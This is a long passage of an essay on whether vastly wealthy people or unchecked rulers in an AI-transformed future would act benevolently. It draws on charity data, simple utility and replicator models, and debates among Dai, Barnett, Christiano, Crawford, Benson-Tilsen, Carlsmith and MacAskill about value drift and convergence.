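The calculation assumes that each extra unit she gives away matters as much to her as the first. Suppose instead that giving has diminishing returns for her, just as her own consumption does, so that her satisfaction is s·ln(x) + b·ln(W − x). She then gives away a fixed share, b/(s + b), which is about 0.1% however rich she becomes. With a million, she gives away about 1,000, compared with 999,000 under the original assumption.

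Concern for others can fade as she gets richer and still come to direct most of her spending, as long as it fades more slowly than her selfish wants do. If the value of the next unit she spends on herself falls with the square of the amount she spends on herself, and her concern for others is still logarithmic, she gives away 1% of her wealth when she has 10 units, half when she has 2,000 and 97% when she has a million.

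How quickly a rich person's concern for others fades as she gives probably depends on what she is concerned about. If she wants other people to do well, helping the next hungry person is as valuable to her as helping the previous one, so she has no reason to slow down until nobody is hungry. Suppose she ruled eight billion people who depended on her for everything, and cared about each of them a billionth as much as about herself. Even if each person's welfare, including her own, rose only with the logarithm of their wealth, she would give them eight ninths of what she had, because her concern for all of them would add up to eight times her concern for herself. To give them only 0.1%, she would have to care about each one roughly an eight-trillionth as much as about herself.

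But perhaps she mainly wants to *have helped*, and a modest gift is enough for that. In the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked people how much they would pay for nets to stop migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answers were $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. The questions were hypothetical, and people may care more about numbers when the victims are human. Still, if most people's concern works like this, wealth won't make them much more generous.

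Another difficulty is that people value some goods, called positional goods, because they have more of them than others do. Suppose our person also gains p for each unit by which she outspends a rival. If p is 0.0005, half of b, she stops spending on herself at 2,000 instead of 1,000, and any wealth beyond that still goes to others. If p is 0.002, twice b, she never stops. A rival with the same tastes and wealth will also spend everything, so neither gets ahead. Both would be better off if something made them both spend less, which is one reason Robert Frank has long argued for a steep tax on consumption.

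Some selfish wants may not fade as people get richer, even without rivals. If a person could turn resources into more years of life, and valued each year as much as the last, she could spend a very large fortune on herself.

As a person gets richer, a taste for harm could shape her spending in the same way as kindness. If we replace b with h, the satisfaction she gets from each unit she spends on making others suffer, then by the same calculation she devotes 99.9% of a million to it. If she has both tastes and neither fades with spending, she spends everything left over on whichever is stronger, however small the difference. Malevolence, a lasting disposition to harm or dominate others, might therefore barely show in someone of ordinary means but take up most of her spending once she was rich enough. This is a reason to worry about traits that do little damage today.

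### Would people run out of selfish things to buy?

Wei Dai and Matthew Barnett disagree about whether most people are evil, and also about what people would do with vast wealth. Barnett thinks aligned AI, which he defines as AI that tries to do what its users want, would roughly speaking make people much richer, so the best guide to how people will use it is how they use money now. In American data from 2019, the typical household spent about 3% of its income on gifts and charity. People today are many times richer than their ancestors and still mostly look after themselves, their families and their friends. Barnett also doesn't expect companies to sell many AI systems that work for the good of the world, because people who hire a worker generally want the work done for themselves.

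Barnett doesn't think this would necessarily be bad for humans, since if everyone is rich, a world where each person spends on herself may be no worse than one where each spends on everybody else. He is worried about animals, and about AI systems if they can suffer. If the capacity to suffer made an AI system more productive, its owner would have to give up some of that productivity to spare it. In the spending model, the harm would grow with W rather than x, because it would come from producing the wealth. An owner who wanted only 1,000 for herself could be responsible for suffering on the scale of a million, unless she cared enough to pay to prevent it.

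Dai asked Barnett why people who each owned a significant fraction of a solar system couldn't satisfy 99% of their selfish desires with less than 1% of it. He pointed out that billionaires already consume a much smaller share of their income than the average person does, and suggested that most people haven't yet run out of selfish things to buy. Barnett answered that it is very unclear whether selfish desires can be satisfied in this sense.

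Dai admits that his argument rests partly on not being able to imagine what people would buy. This is fairly weak evidence, since a farmer in 1700 could not have listed most of what a modern family buys. But a modern family's budget is negligible next to the resources of a solar system. The exception Dai worries about is positional goods, though he would rather treat them as a separate problem from selfish consumption. He also worries about arms races and other wasteful competition. Barnett replies that competition has tended to increase total consumption in the past, although he notes elsewhere that during the Second World War Germany spent more on the war than on consumer goods.

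Both could be right about the part of the question each cares about most. Dai's claim is about where selfish spending stops. Even if it stops below 1%, the other 99% will do strangers no good if its owners use it to outdo one another or don't care about strangers.

### What people give away now

Americans gave a record $617 billion to charity in 2025, according to Giving USA's *charitable giving rose to $617.20 billion in 2025* (2026). But *Wise Giving Wednesday* (2026), from the charity monitor Give.org, reports that individual giving was only 1.7% of disposable income, down from 2.4% in 2000 and 2005. Incomes grew considerably over that period, so the decline favours Barnett. Including the $62 billion people left to charity in their wills would raise the 2025 share to about 2%.

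The decline doesn't necessarily mean that people care less. Religious organisations receive more than any other kind of charity, and many Americans have stopped going to church. People also help strangers through government. Rich countries spent well under 1% of national income on pensions, health care and poor relief in the late nineteenth century, and they now spend around a fifth. Voters benefit from much of this themselves, but some of it helps people they will never meet. Concern for people abroad looks much weaker. The $33 billion that Giving USA counts as going to international causes is about 0.14% of American disposable income, even if households gave all of it.

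Comparing people with different incomes is another way to test the two views. Meer and Priday (2021), in *Generosity Across the Income and Wealth Distributions*, used a long-running survey of American families and found that richer people are more likely to give and give more in total. Generocity (2020) reports that someone earning $400,000 a year is 27 percentage points more likely to donate than someone earning $17,000, even after accounting for age, race, religion and employment. But families at every income level gave about the same share of their income, between 1.4% and 2% on average, once Meer and Priday limited the influence of a few extreme cases. Researchers used to think that the poor and the rich gave larger shares than the middle class, but much of the evidence came from tax returns, which record gifts only for households that itemise their deductions. EconoFact explains that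 low-income households that itemise tend to be unusually generous, and many are retired people giving from their savings. *The U-Shaped Charitable-Giving Curve* (2024) notes that scholars still argue about how the share given varies with income.

The version of the model with two logarithms predicts a flat share, with b at about 2% of s. One would not expect a flat share if most people stopped wanting things for themselves at some ordinary level of income. However, $400,000 is only about 24 times $17,000, and Dai is talking about people millions of times richer than anyone in the survey. Everyone surveyed might still be below the point where their selfish spending stops.

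Wealth may affect giving more than income does. One of the researchers told Philanthropy Daily that families with more savings and other assets give away a larger share of their income, even though that share doesn't vary with income. This offers Dai some support, but wealthy families may be more generous because their savings make them feel secure, rather than because they have run out of things to buy.

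Giving by the very rich is the closest thing to a direct test. When the American investor Warren Buffett pledged his fortune to charity in 2010, he wrote that spending more than 1% of it on himself and his family would make them no happier, which is almost exactly Dai's point. Yet in Forbes's recent rankings of giving by the 400 richest Americans, only about a dozen had given away a fifth or more of their fortunes, and most had given away less than a twentieth. Duquette (2018), in *Inequality and philanthropy*, also found in data from 1917 to 2012 that the richest Americans tended to give a smaller share of their income when inequality was high.

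The rich provide a growing share of the money that charities receive. In *The Evolving Distribution of Giving in the United States* (2021), Duquette found that the biggest donors' share of household donations rose sharply between 1960 and 2012. Fortune (2026) reports that the kinds of giving the wealthy favour are still growing. This can happen without the rich becoming more generous, simply because they own a larger share of the wealth.

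Billionaires thus seem to bear out Dai on consumption and Barnett on benevolence. They spend little of their wealth on themselves and, so far, most have given little of it away. They keep the rest, usually as shares in companies. Some enjoy the control or their rank among the rich, some want to leave the money to their children, and some intend to give it away later. Even rich people may be able to leave the giving to somebody richer. In a survey cited by *Wise Giving Wednesday*, 59% of people with household incomes above $70,000 who had stopped giving agreed that others with significantly more money should give instead.

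If people differ in how their concern for others fades, the average person may matter less than who ends up with the wealth. If everyone has a million, and one person in ten follows the first formula while the other nine follow the version with two logarithms, about 10% of all wealth goes to help others, nearly all of it from the one in ten. If those people gained a larger share of the wealth over time, total giving would rise even if nobody became kinder.

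### Does patience favour altruists?

In *Why might the future be good?*, Christiano argues that competition need not wear away kindness until only selfishness is left, though many people assume it will. Somebody who wants to fill the universe with happy people and somebody who wants to fill it with copies of himself have the same reasons to survive, defend themselves and gather resources first. They differ only in what they eventually do with those resources, so there is no particular reason to expect selection to favour the selfish one.

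Christiano thinks history looks different for two reasons. Animals, including people, seldom plan backwards from distant goals, so evolution had to give them direct urges to eat, fight and breed. Parents also can't pass on their values reliably, and even a charitable foundation has to hire staff, whose values slowly replace the founder's. If people could choose the values of their successors, for example by building machines that share them, selection could act on those values directly. Christiano thinks it would then favour patience, because people who care about the distant future save more, may have more children, and use their political influence on lasting changes.

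Suppose investments return 5% a year. Impatient people spend 4% of their wealth each year, so it grows by 1%, while patient people spend 1%, so theirs grows by 4%. If the patient start with 1% of all wealth, they will own about 16% after a century and 78% after two.

This shows why patient people might come to hold more of the wealth, but a patient miser's fortune grows just as fast as a patient altruist's. Christiano therefore also has to claim that people's wishes about the distant future are mostly altruistic. He thinks people who consider the distant future tend to give answers that others would praise, and that few want their own family or nation to take a large share of civilisation's resources. He also thinks concern for others widens as people's basic needs are met. Overall, he guesses that a future shaped by humanity's long-term wishes would be perhaps ten times worse than one shaped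 by his own values, but probably not a thousand times worse. He acknowledges that his impressions come mostly from academics and intellectuals.

People's wishes about the distant future may also be kind partly because they require no sacrifice now. Nobody knows whether a man who says he wants all of humanity to flourish in a thousand years would still say so if he could keep a galaxy for himself.

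The patient altruists in this story also win because they put off helping. If one of them gives away 3% of her wealth each year on top of the 1% she spends, her wealth grows by only 1% a year, and she falls behind as fast as the impatient do. This selection favours people who postpone their generosity for centuries, and it is hard to tell from outside whether they are postponing it or have none, as with billionaires who haven't yet given their money away.

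Christiano's readers also objected that minds that reliably keep their goals might be less efficient than minds that don't, and lose to them before patience becomes an advantage. He replied that a competitor that can't reason about the future seems weak in the long run, unless it first wins some irreversible victory, such as killing everyone else. He thought it more likely than not that humanity would get through the transition to machine intelligence with its values intact, but put the chance well below 90%.

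### Altruists, fanatics and everyone else

Crawford tested Christiano's optimism with the replicator equation, which biologists use to describe how the shares of different types in a population change. For each group i,

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ·(fᵢ − f̄)

where xᵢ is the group's share of the population, fᵢ is how fast it spreads, and f̄ is the average over everyone. A group grows if it spreads faster than average. "Spreading" can mean having children or winning converts, and Crawford assumes at first that each person has equal influence.

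In Crawford's first example, altruists, meaning people who care about the long-run future and roughly share Christiano's values, start at 1%. Everyone else cares mainly about the near term. If the altruists spread even slightly faster, their share eventually approaches 100%. Crawford gives them an advantage of 0.1 and says they reach 5% within 7 units of time, but his equation gives about 16.5. The ratio of altruists to others has to grow from 1:99 to 5:95, a factor of about 5.2. It grows by a factor of e^(0.1t), so t is ln(5.2)/0.1. If a unit is a decade, that is 165 years instead of 70. His figures for an advantage of 0.5, about 10% after 5 units and 60% after 10, do fit the equation. The slip doesn't affect his argument, but Christiano's process is slower than the paper suggests.

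Crawford then adds a group of fanatics, who also care about the distant future. They start at 0.2% and spread at a rate of 1.8, compared with 1.5 for the altruists and 1 for everyone else. The equation gives these shares:

| Time | Altruists | Fanatics | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.2% | 98.8% |
| 5 | 10% | 9% | 81% |
| 8.4 | 20% | 50% | 30% |
| 10 | 18% | 71% | 12% |
| 15 | 5% | 94% | 0.3% |
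| 20 | 1% | 99% | under 0.01% |

At time 5 the altruists have grown tenfold and still outnumber the fanatics, so they might well think they are succeeding. They peak at about 20%, when the fanatics have pulled the average rate up to 1.5 and the altruists no longer spread faster than average. With fixed rates, starting small only delays the fanatics. If they began as one person in a million, they would overtake the altruists at about time 31 instead of 5.4.

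Crawford acknowledges that no group keeps the same rate forever. In another of his examples, the altruists start at 5% and spread steadily at a rate of 1.5, while each of several fanatical groups booms briefly at 2 but otherwise spreads at only 0.8. Some fanatical group is always spreading faster than the altruists, yet the altruists eventually outnumber them all. A group's success depends on its average rate over the long run. Nazism grew explosively in the early 1930s but had very few open followers twenty years later.

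A group's success may also turn others against it. In a December 2025 talk (*Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*), Millidge said that when a species becomes too common, species with different strategies gain an advantage. He compared this to a coalition forming against whoever is about to take over. Such resistance makes a large difference in Crawford's model. Suppose, purely for illustration, that it lowers only the fanatics' rate, from 1.8 to 1.8 − x, where x is their share of the population. They then level off at 30%, where their rate equals the altruists' 1.5, and the altruists make up the other 70%. If every group meets the same resistance as it grows, the fanatics end up with 65% and the altruists 35%.

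A group's influence depends on more than its size. Altruists may have better judgement and find it easier to cooperate with others, while fanatics are readier to seize power and silence people. Crawford also doubts that altruists will have more influence than people who hardly think about the future. Someone who cares a great deal about the next million years, and knows how little she understands, has good reason to hesitate before doing anything drastic, a reason that someone who cares about the next election lacks. As an example, Crawford cites President Trump's withdrawal from the Paris climate agreement. He thinks the decision could have had large long-term effects, although Trump was probably not thinking about them.

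Crawford concludes that nobody can assign a sensible probability to the future being good. This seems a little too strong, because people can study how quickly movements have spread and collapsed. But the model does undermine Christiano's confidence, because although patient people may win, some of the most patient are fanatics.

### Futures that nobody chooses

In Crawford's examples, somebody's values always prevail. Competition could also lead to a world that hardly anyone would have picked. Assadi calls this an evolutionary future in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* He thinks farming is a historical example. Early farmers were worse fed and had more diseases than hunter-gatherers, but the same land could support many more of them, so they tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming. Nobody decided that humanity should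 farm, and most people might well have voted against it.

Something similar could happen to minds. *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) describes scenarios in which unrestrained competition keeps producing complex and intelligent organisations while gradually eliminating the kinds of being we care about. If digital minds that felt nothing did the same work slightly more cheaply, minds with feelings might slowly disappear. Settlers in space who wanted anything besides more settlements might lose ground to those who wanted nothing else. In a July 2025 talk, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith compared value systems like this, which pursue growth and power for their own sake, to locusts.

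The locusts are a problem for Christiano because an altruist eventually has to spend something on making lives good, and a locust never does. Suppose the two start with equal resources, and each year the altruist spends 0.1% of hers on other people's happiness while the locust reinvests everything. After 1,000 years, she has 37% as much as the locust. After 10,000 years, she has about 1/22,000 as much. She can avoid falling behind by delaying this spending until the competition ends, if it ever does.

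Assadi identifies three conditions that might prevent an evolutionary future. A world government could ban practices that give an advantage but that nobody wants. Without one, states or other powerful groups might coordinate well enough to do the same. Failing that, defence could become so much easier than attack that each group could ignore its rivals and live as it liked. If none of these conditions holds, he doesn't see how an evolutionary future could be prevented. The probability of such a future is therefore at least the product of three numbers: the chance that there is no world government, the chance that coordination fails if there is none, and the chance that defence isn't strong enough if both are missing. With made-up figures of 60%, 70% and 50%, the result is 21%. This is a minimum because a government or coalition might exist and still not use its power in this way, though Assadi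 would reduce the figure to allow for human extinction or a takeover by AI.

The multiplication can also favour the optimist. If each condition had an 80% chance of holding when the earlier ones failed, the minimum would be below 1%, even though no single condition was close to certain.

People and countries sometimes coordinate without a government over them. In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, divided their waters into numbered spots, drew lots for them and moved along by one each day, and they enforced the system themselves. Countries agreed to limit the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. But rivals who make a deal need to know that the other side will keep it. Assadi discusses the idea that they could jointly build machines to enforce their treaties, and uses a 2015 contest to show that such machines might contain a hidden cheat. Programmers competed to write innocent-looking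 software for verifying nuclear disarmament that would secretly give false results. The winning program could make an object with very little nuclear material pass as a warhead.

He also considers that wealth may make rivals more willing to compromise, because people who are already rich gain less from each extra unit. Selfish wants fade in this way, which is what made our wealthy person generous. A benevolent desire that never fades would make abundance go further, but it could also make a ruler harder to satisfy and war more attractive. Suppose two rulers each have a million units of wealth, and one of them would have a 60% chance of winning a war that destroys a tenth of everything and leaves the loser with almost nothing. If she values wealth logarithmically, her expected satisfaction is about 13.8 from peace and 8.6 from war, so she keeps the peace. If every unit is worth the same to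 her, because she wants to save more souls or create more happy people, peace is worth 1,000,000 to her and war 1,080,000, so she prefers war. The other ruler could buy her off with 54% of the total, but she might use the extra resources to demand more.

A lasting advantage for defence would remove the need for agreement. Before people could cross oceans reliably, foragers on the Andaman Islands kept their way of life because farmers couldn't reach them. In tens of billions of years, the expansion of the universe will leave groups of galaxies unable to affect one another. If defence becomes dominant much sooner than that, altruists could compete as hard as anyone until they are safe and spend freely afterwards, as Christiano hopes. One commenter on Carlsmith's talk guessed that ignoring the locusts altogether would lose about 20% of the future's value, but thought serious precautions would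 be necessary if defence in space proved too weak.

These conditions would also protect whoever held resources when they arrived. Assadi warns that a world government could be a tyranny, and Tomasik (2013), in *The Future of Darwinism*, expects that ending large-scale competition would probably not end suffering. If each group's share of the population in Crawford's example were also its share of the world's resources, a perfect defence at time 5 would leave the altruists and the fanatics with roughly a tenth each. If it came at time 15, the fanatics would keep 94% for ever.

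## Whether people would become better with unlimited time to reflect

A perfect defence would let owners keep what they have, but they could still change their minds. If the fanatics who held 94% of everything grew kind over the next hundred thousand years, their victory would matter much less. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen conjectures that people's better motives build on themselves more than their worse ones do. If so, even a bad ruler might eventually preside over a good world.

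He first published this as a handful of remarks, and supplied most of the steps while arguing with people who doubted it. They go roughly as follows:

1. People want to stay more or less human and to live among others who are more or less human.
2. A ruler who could live for ever and do as she liked would therefore choose both, and keep choosing them for thousands or millions of years.
3. While she did, ordinary human motives would keep working on her.
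4. Over that length of time, those motives may lead her to care about everyone.

Benson-Tilsen's case for the fourth step starts from companionship. He thinks nearly everyone wants to talk with somebody, look at things together, and understand and be understood. A puppet can't provide this, because a real companion has a mind you can't fully predict and needs some say over her own future. So a ruler who wants company has a reason not to crush everybody. Companions also pick up each other's ways of thinking and pass them on to their other companions, and he expects this to eventually bind everyone together.

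He also doubts that people could go on hating someone as they learned more and more about him, though it is easy to hate someone they know little about. He claims only that knowledge increases the *capacity* for love more than the capacity for hatred, not that people who know each other well will love each other. As an exception, he admits that somebody who wants to ruin everything you value can do it more thoroughly if he knows you well.

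Benson-Tilsen wonders whether there are only 10,000 people alive today, or perhaps none, whose rule as emperor would lead to a world worse than nothing after a million years. He offers the number as something to think about, not as an estimate. It is about one person in 800,000, a tiny fraction of those with psychopathy.

### Testing a claim about a million years

One commenter objected that husbands and wives know each other about as well as anyone does, yet many marriages end in bitter divorce. Benson-Tilsen replied that he was talking about millennia, and that nobody would stay in a stale marriage for a thousand years. When the commenter asked how he could have reached a conclusion that nobody could disprove, he said that it did have some connection with evidence. He suggested looking at peoples who have been in contact for thousands of years, though he doubted that any case was comparable.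 He told another sceptic that people often reason fairly well about things that have never happened.

Ordinary evidence can test parts of the conjecture. In 2006 Thomas Pettigrew and Linda Tropp pooled 515 studies of contact between groups and found that people with more contact tended to be less prejudiced (an average correlation of about −0.2). This may be because prejudiced people avoid contact. But in 2019 Elizabeth Levy Paluck and colleagues reviewed 27 studies that had assigned contact at random and measured its effects after a delay, and most of these also found that it reduced prejudice. This gives limited support to the claim about knowledge, because contact seems to work better when people meet as equals, which a ruler and her subjects can't easily do.

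People commit fewer crimes as they get older, which might mean that they grow kinder. The commenter who raised this also thought they might just be less active. An emperor could presumably keep the body and hormones of a 25-year-old man, so whatever calms people down in middle age might never happen to him.

### What might go wrong first

Thane Ruthenis, the most persistent critic, thought it hardly mattered whether people grow kinder over thousands of years, because a new ruler would probably do something irreversible long before then. Such a ruler might kill everyone for raw materials, or lock them into a totalitarian state and forget about them. Benson-Tilsen granted that Genghis Khan might spend his first 200 years killing and raping, but asked what would happen after that and why anyone should be confident that the damage would be permanent.

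A ruler who becomes kinder over time still can't undo some kinds of damage, such as killing people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she needs 200 years to become kinder and has a 1% chance each year of doing irreversible damage. The chance that she does none in that time is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%.

Benson-Tilsen replies that she would rule with the help of a corrigible AI, one that helps its user notice and correct mistakes. It wouldn't carry out an irreversible order that she would not have given had she understood the consequences. Ruthenis asked whether it should follow her impulse, her view after five minutes' thought, or the view she would reach after a course of lessons the AI had picked. He expects that an ordinary person, with settled ideas about who the villains are, would tell it to shut up. Her defence doesn't answer his objection, because a safeguard against acts she would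 regret wouldn't prevent acts that she understands and wants.

A ruler might also decide that empathy was a weakness and have her own removed, and then she would have no reason to restore it. Or she might freeze her values so that no friendship or argument could change them. Benson-Tilsen accepts that anything could happen if she turns herself into something inhuman, but he asks who would want to. Ruthenis answered that he takes deliberate steps to stop anyone from arguing him out of his commitment to human flourishing. Benson-Tilsen guessed that Ruthenis was confused about what he wanted.

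Perhaps he was, but plenty of people try to put their values beyond revision. Monks take vows for life, and Germany's constitution forbids any amendment that would abandon human dignity. Far fewer people want to cut out part of their own humanity, so Benson-Tilsen has a point about the more extreme changes. But it is easy to imagine a ruler who merely wanted to stay loyal to her cause, and she would have to freeze her values only once.

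The longest argument was about the company people would choose to keep. Ruthenis imagined a racist ruler who surrounds himself with racist friends. They would never have to learn anything about other people, and such groups, he said, don't seem to deradicalise on their own. Benson-Tilsen replied that they would get bored. With no other races around, they would have nobody to direct their racism at, and over thousands of years they would turn to mathematics, art and self-examination, and judge people by their taste in those. One day they might find the people they had shut away interesting too, and invite them in. Ruthenis thought they were more likely to relieve their boredom by wiping their memories or creating new companions who agreed with them.

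This is the strongest objection, because it accepts the first three steps. It grants that the ruler stays human and has real friends who argue with him as equals, but he needs only a few of them. The citizens of ancient Athens debated one another as equals and owned slaves. Benson-Tilsen points out that most people wouldn't swap their loved ones for improved copies, but that attachment protects only the loved ones. Even if his story about the racists came true, the people in the enclosure would have spent thousands of years there.

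A ruler could also do great harm through callousness, without hating anyone. Ruthenis pictures one who thinks something should probably be done about the rest of humanity, skims a draft law, approves it and moves on, much as officials do today with decisions that affect millions. Benson-Tilsen again asked why the result would last. A better answer may be that with capable enough machines, making everybody's life good would require almost no sacrifice from a ruler, so she would do it if she were even slightly more inclined to help than to harm. Such a ruler would correct her law once she learned what it had done. But many participants in dictator games chose not to find out how their choices affected others, and a ruler could stay ignorant for much longer.

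### Slightly wrong values

Even if a ruler escapes all these dangers and becomes much kinder, it is unclear how close her values would have to be to the right ones. In *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith explores the worry that being close may not be enough.

The worry was first about AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote early on about its dangers, argued that a future not guided in detail by human values would contain almost nothing of worth. Without the human dislike of boredom, it might consist of one excellent experience repeated for ever. A future without consciousness might be a busy civilisation with nobody there to enjoy it. The usual example of such a failure is an AI that turns everything into paperclips.

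The argument depends on the idea that two sets of values can recommend the same acts in familiar situations but very different acts to someone with unlimited power. Carlsmith borrows the blogger Scott Alexander's comparison of moral theories to train lines in the San Francisco area. Any train will do between Balboa Park and West Oakland, but after that the red line goes to Richmond and the green line to Warm Springs, on opposite sides of the map. Similarly, religious and utilitarian moralists both tell people to give to the poor and not to steal from them, but a universe built for worship would look nothing like one built for pleasure.

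The argument applies to humans as well as machines, so Carlsmith asks how many people would pass the test. Some of his own friends would be content with endless repetition of the best experience, or with life in a simulation, both of which Yudkowsky considers worthless futures. A classical utilitarian and a negative utilitarian, who cares only about reducing suffering, may think in the same style and read the same blogs, but the first would fill the universe with bliss while the second might prefer it empty. Even two classical utilitarians might disagree about which pleasure is best. And many people's aims conflict simply because they mostly want good things for themselves and their families.

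Carlsmith says nobody has defended the hypothesis that people would agree after enough reflection, which he calls strong and convenient. He challenges it by applying Yudkowsky's reasoning about AI to humans. If you wrongly believe that a weak bridge will hold, you find out when it collapses, but nothing comparable happens if you want the wrong thing. An AI that made its jumbled motives consistent could therefore end up with any of a great many sets of values. Human motives are also jumbled, and how people make them consistent also depends on accidents. People's starting values are closer to each other's than to a machine's, but nobody has shown that they are close enough for people to agree.

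This reasoning becomes absurd at its limit. If every small difference in values is fatal, I can trust only my present self with the future. I can't even trust myself tomorrow, since reading a book might change my values slightly. Carlsmith rejects this conclusion and thinks a great many people would create a far better future than one full of paperclips.

### How fragile value is

How much a small difference in values matters depends on the kind of difference. Suppose a ruler divides 100 units of effort between happiness (h) and knowledge (k) according to the weight she puts on each. Bob, one of her subjects, wants both and rates the result at √(h·k), so a world with only one of them is worthless to him. He rates an even split highest, at 50.

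| Ruler's weight on happiness and knowledge | Bob's rating | Share of the best possible |
|---|---|---|
| 50 : 50 | 50 | 100% |
| 60 : 40 | 49 | 98% |
| 90 : 10 | 30 | 60% |
| 99 : 1 | 10 | 20% |
| 100 : 0 | 0 | 0% |

Bob loses little if the ruler's emphasis differs moderately from his, even though she pursues her own values as hard as she can. He loses everything only if she leaves out something he considers essential. If he considered the two goods interchangeable, and rated the world at h + k, her choice between them wouldn't matter to him.

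Yudkowsky's examples all remove something completely, and Carlsmith cites Katja Grace, another writer on AI risk, who points out that this is a rather particular way for values to differ slightly. Many human disagreements are about emphasis, as when two people both value liberty and equality but rank them differently. For these, the fear of fragility seems exaggerated. But people sometimes do leave things out. A ruler who gives no weight to animals, or to a people she despises, is in the bottom row of the table as far as they are concerned. The table also assumes that Bob and the ruler mean the same thing by happiness. If each wants one very specific kind of experience and regards the other's as worthless, a tiny difference in definition puts Bob back at zero.

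A commenter on Carlsmith's essay pointed out that people already share the world with billions of others whose values differ from theirs. If that were dangerous in itself, everyone should dread population growth, because each new person reduces the influence of those already here. Yet most people are probably no worse off among eight billion than they would be among 800 million. This is a fair point about a world where no one is in charge and strangers trade and obey the same laws, but it is less reassuring about a ruler who can do without other people.

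### Agreement today and progress so far

Carlsmith leaves open how much people would agree after reflection. The philosopher William MacAskill and his colleague Fin Moorhouse took up that question in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025). They assume that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the possible value, and ask whether, under reasonably good conditions, most people with power would come to an accurate view of what is good and be strongly moved to pursue it. If so, even a dictator would have a good chance of producing an excellent future. A surprising number of people who read drafts believed this, but MacAskill and Moorhouse don't.

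People with very different outlooks all favour health, wealth and freedom, but these are useful whatever else you want, so this is weak evidence that humanity is close to agreeing on what ultimately matters. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks only the satisfaction of preferences matters will both build hospitals. With enough technology, the first might aim for a state of uniform bliss in which people hardly have preferences, which the second would consider a poor sort of life.

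People also agree partly because they would suffer for disagreeing. In 1890, under heavy pressure from the American government, the president of the Mormon Church announced a revelation against polygamy, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. Their disapproval may be sincere, but it began as a response to pressure that a ruler does not face.

Besides, nobody has reflected for very long. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare people to walkers who set out from the same spot. After ten metres, they are close together whichever way they went. Two walkers whose directions differ by one degree are 17 centimetres apart at that point, and about 2.8 kilometres apart after 160 kilometres. The comparison assumes that nothing draws the walkers towards the same place, which Benson-Tilsen disputes. Still, it shows why agreement among people who have reflected only briefly can't settle the matter.

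The abolition of slavery and the spread of democracy look like evidence that something draws people in the right direction, but MacAskill and Moorhouse give several reasons for caution. People who grew up with modern values will naturally think that history has been moving towards better values. The trend may also have been an accident. If China had industrialised first, the prevailing values might be less individualistic, and if Germany had won the Second World War, they might be much more authoritarian. Or perhaps liberal societies did well because industrial economies reward them, in which case the trend could stop once human labour no longer matters. Buchanan and Powell's theory that security makes people more concerned for outsiders gives more reason to hope that the trend would continue, since a rich future might be a secure one.

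Progress also looks less steady if one counts the ways people have come to do more harm. Factory farms didn't exist in 1900, and people now slaughter more than 70 billion land animals a year. Slaves, workers and women won their rights partly by demanding them, but chickens can't do that, and neither can people who don't exist yet or digital minds designed to enjoy serving. Many of the decisions that matter most to the long-run future may concern beings who won't demand better treatment.

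These arguments are better evidence that moral progress might stop short than that it was an illusion. Defenders of slavery relied on false claims about enslaved people, and greater knowledge exposes such claims. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that AI advisers could correct many factual and logical errors. An adviser might change the mind of a ruler who lets Bob's village starve because she wrongly believes it is hiding grain, but if she knew the facts and didn't care about the village, there would be no mistake to correct.

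### Wanting whatever is good

MacAskill and Moorhouse also set a high bar for motivation. They ask whether people would want to promote the good *de dicto*, meaning whatever turns out to be good. Someone who is good only *de re* wants particular things that happen to be good, such as helping the poor or supporting a friend, and wouldn't change course if they learned that something else was better.

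They require *de dicto* motivation because the best futures may depend on things that hardly anyone cares about now. A ruler who cares only about what she already loves has no reason to look for what she has missed. They suspect most people are like this. Suppose you want to buy your partner a birthday present, but you are fairly sure that after many years of ethical reflection you would give the money to strangers instead. Most people would still buy the present. Those who did consult a wise adviser might act like politicians, who choose advisers that share their outlook and ask them how to carry it out, not whether it is wrong.

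Fundamental goodness doesn't require *de dicto* motivation. Ruth, the honest shopkeeper, cares about her customers and may never have asked what the good is. Her kind of motivation has some appeal. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), the philosopher Michael Smith argued that a good person cares directly about her family, honesty and fairness, and that someone whose only basic desire is to do whatever is right has made a fetish of morality.

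*De dicto* motivation can also lead people badly astray. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn believes that he ought to hand over Jim, who has escaped from slavery, and thinks he will go to hell if he doesn't. He helps Jim anyway because he is fond of him. If Huck had wanted above all to do what was right, he would have turned Jim in. Mao at 27 had decided that his earlier objections to violence were mistaken, and someone willing to accept the conclusion of any argument that persuades him may come to accept terror. Ideally, a ruler would have both motives. Her affection for people could make her suspicious of arguments for hurting them, and she could still be persuaded to care about people she had overlooked.

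If people are good only *de re*, the future could still turn out well by luck or through some helpful mechanism. Trade, for example, has made the world far richer because each side gains from it, though few people ever set out to enrich the whole world. But MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that goodness would arise as a by-product in the same way. Self-interested people have no reason to create happy lives that don't benefit them, and may have reason to create miserable ones that do. Something good in itself, such as knowledge, might also be useful for almost any project, so people will produce some of it whatever their goals, but less than if they valued it for its own sake.

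So a world run by kind but incurious people could be very pleasant by present standards and still fall far short of what was possible. How much this matters depends on what one hopes for. MacAskill once thought that if humanity survives, the future would on average achieve less than 1% of its potential value. He now says 5% to 10%, partly because people with different values might trade with one another. Those who mainly want to avoid tyranny and mass suffering need not be as demanding about motives as he is.

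### If there are moral facts

Whether reflection would lead people to agree about morality depends partly on whether there are moral truths to discover. Moral realists believe that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks. If they are right, careful thinkers might gradually converge on those truths, as astronomers came to agree about the planets.

MacAskill and Moorhouse think convergence is more likely if moral realism is true, but far from certain. A moral truth that doesn't depend on what people want may be very different from anything they want, and could strike most of them as alien. They might then learn it without changing how they act. Externalists think a person can sincerely believe that an act is wrong without being any less inclined to do it. If internalists are right that a moral belief always brings some motivation with it, people who like their lives as they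 are have a reason to avoid learning the truth, just as someone might avoid a lecture about giving to charity for fear of being persuaded to give.

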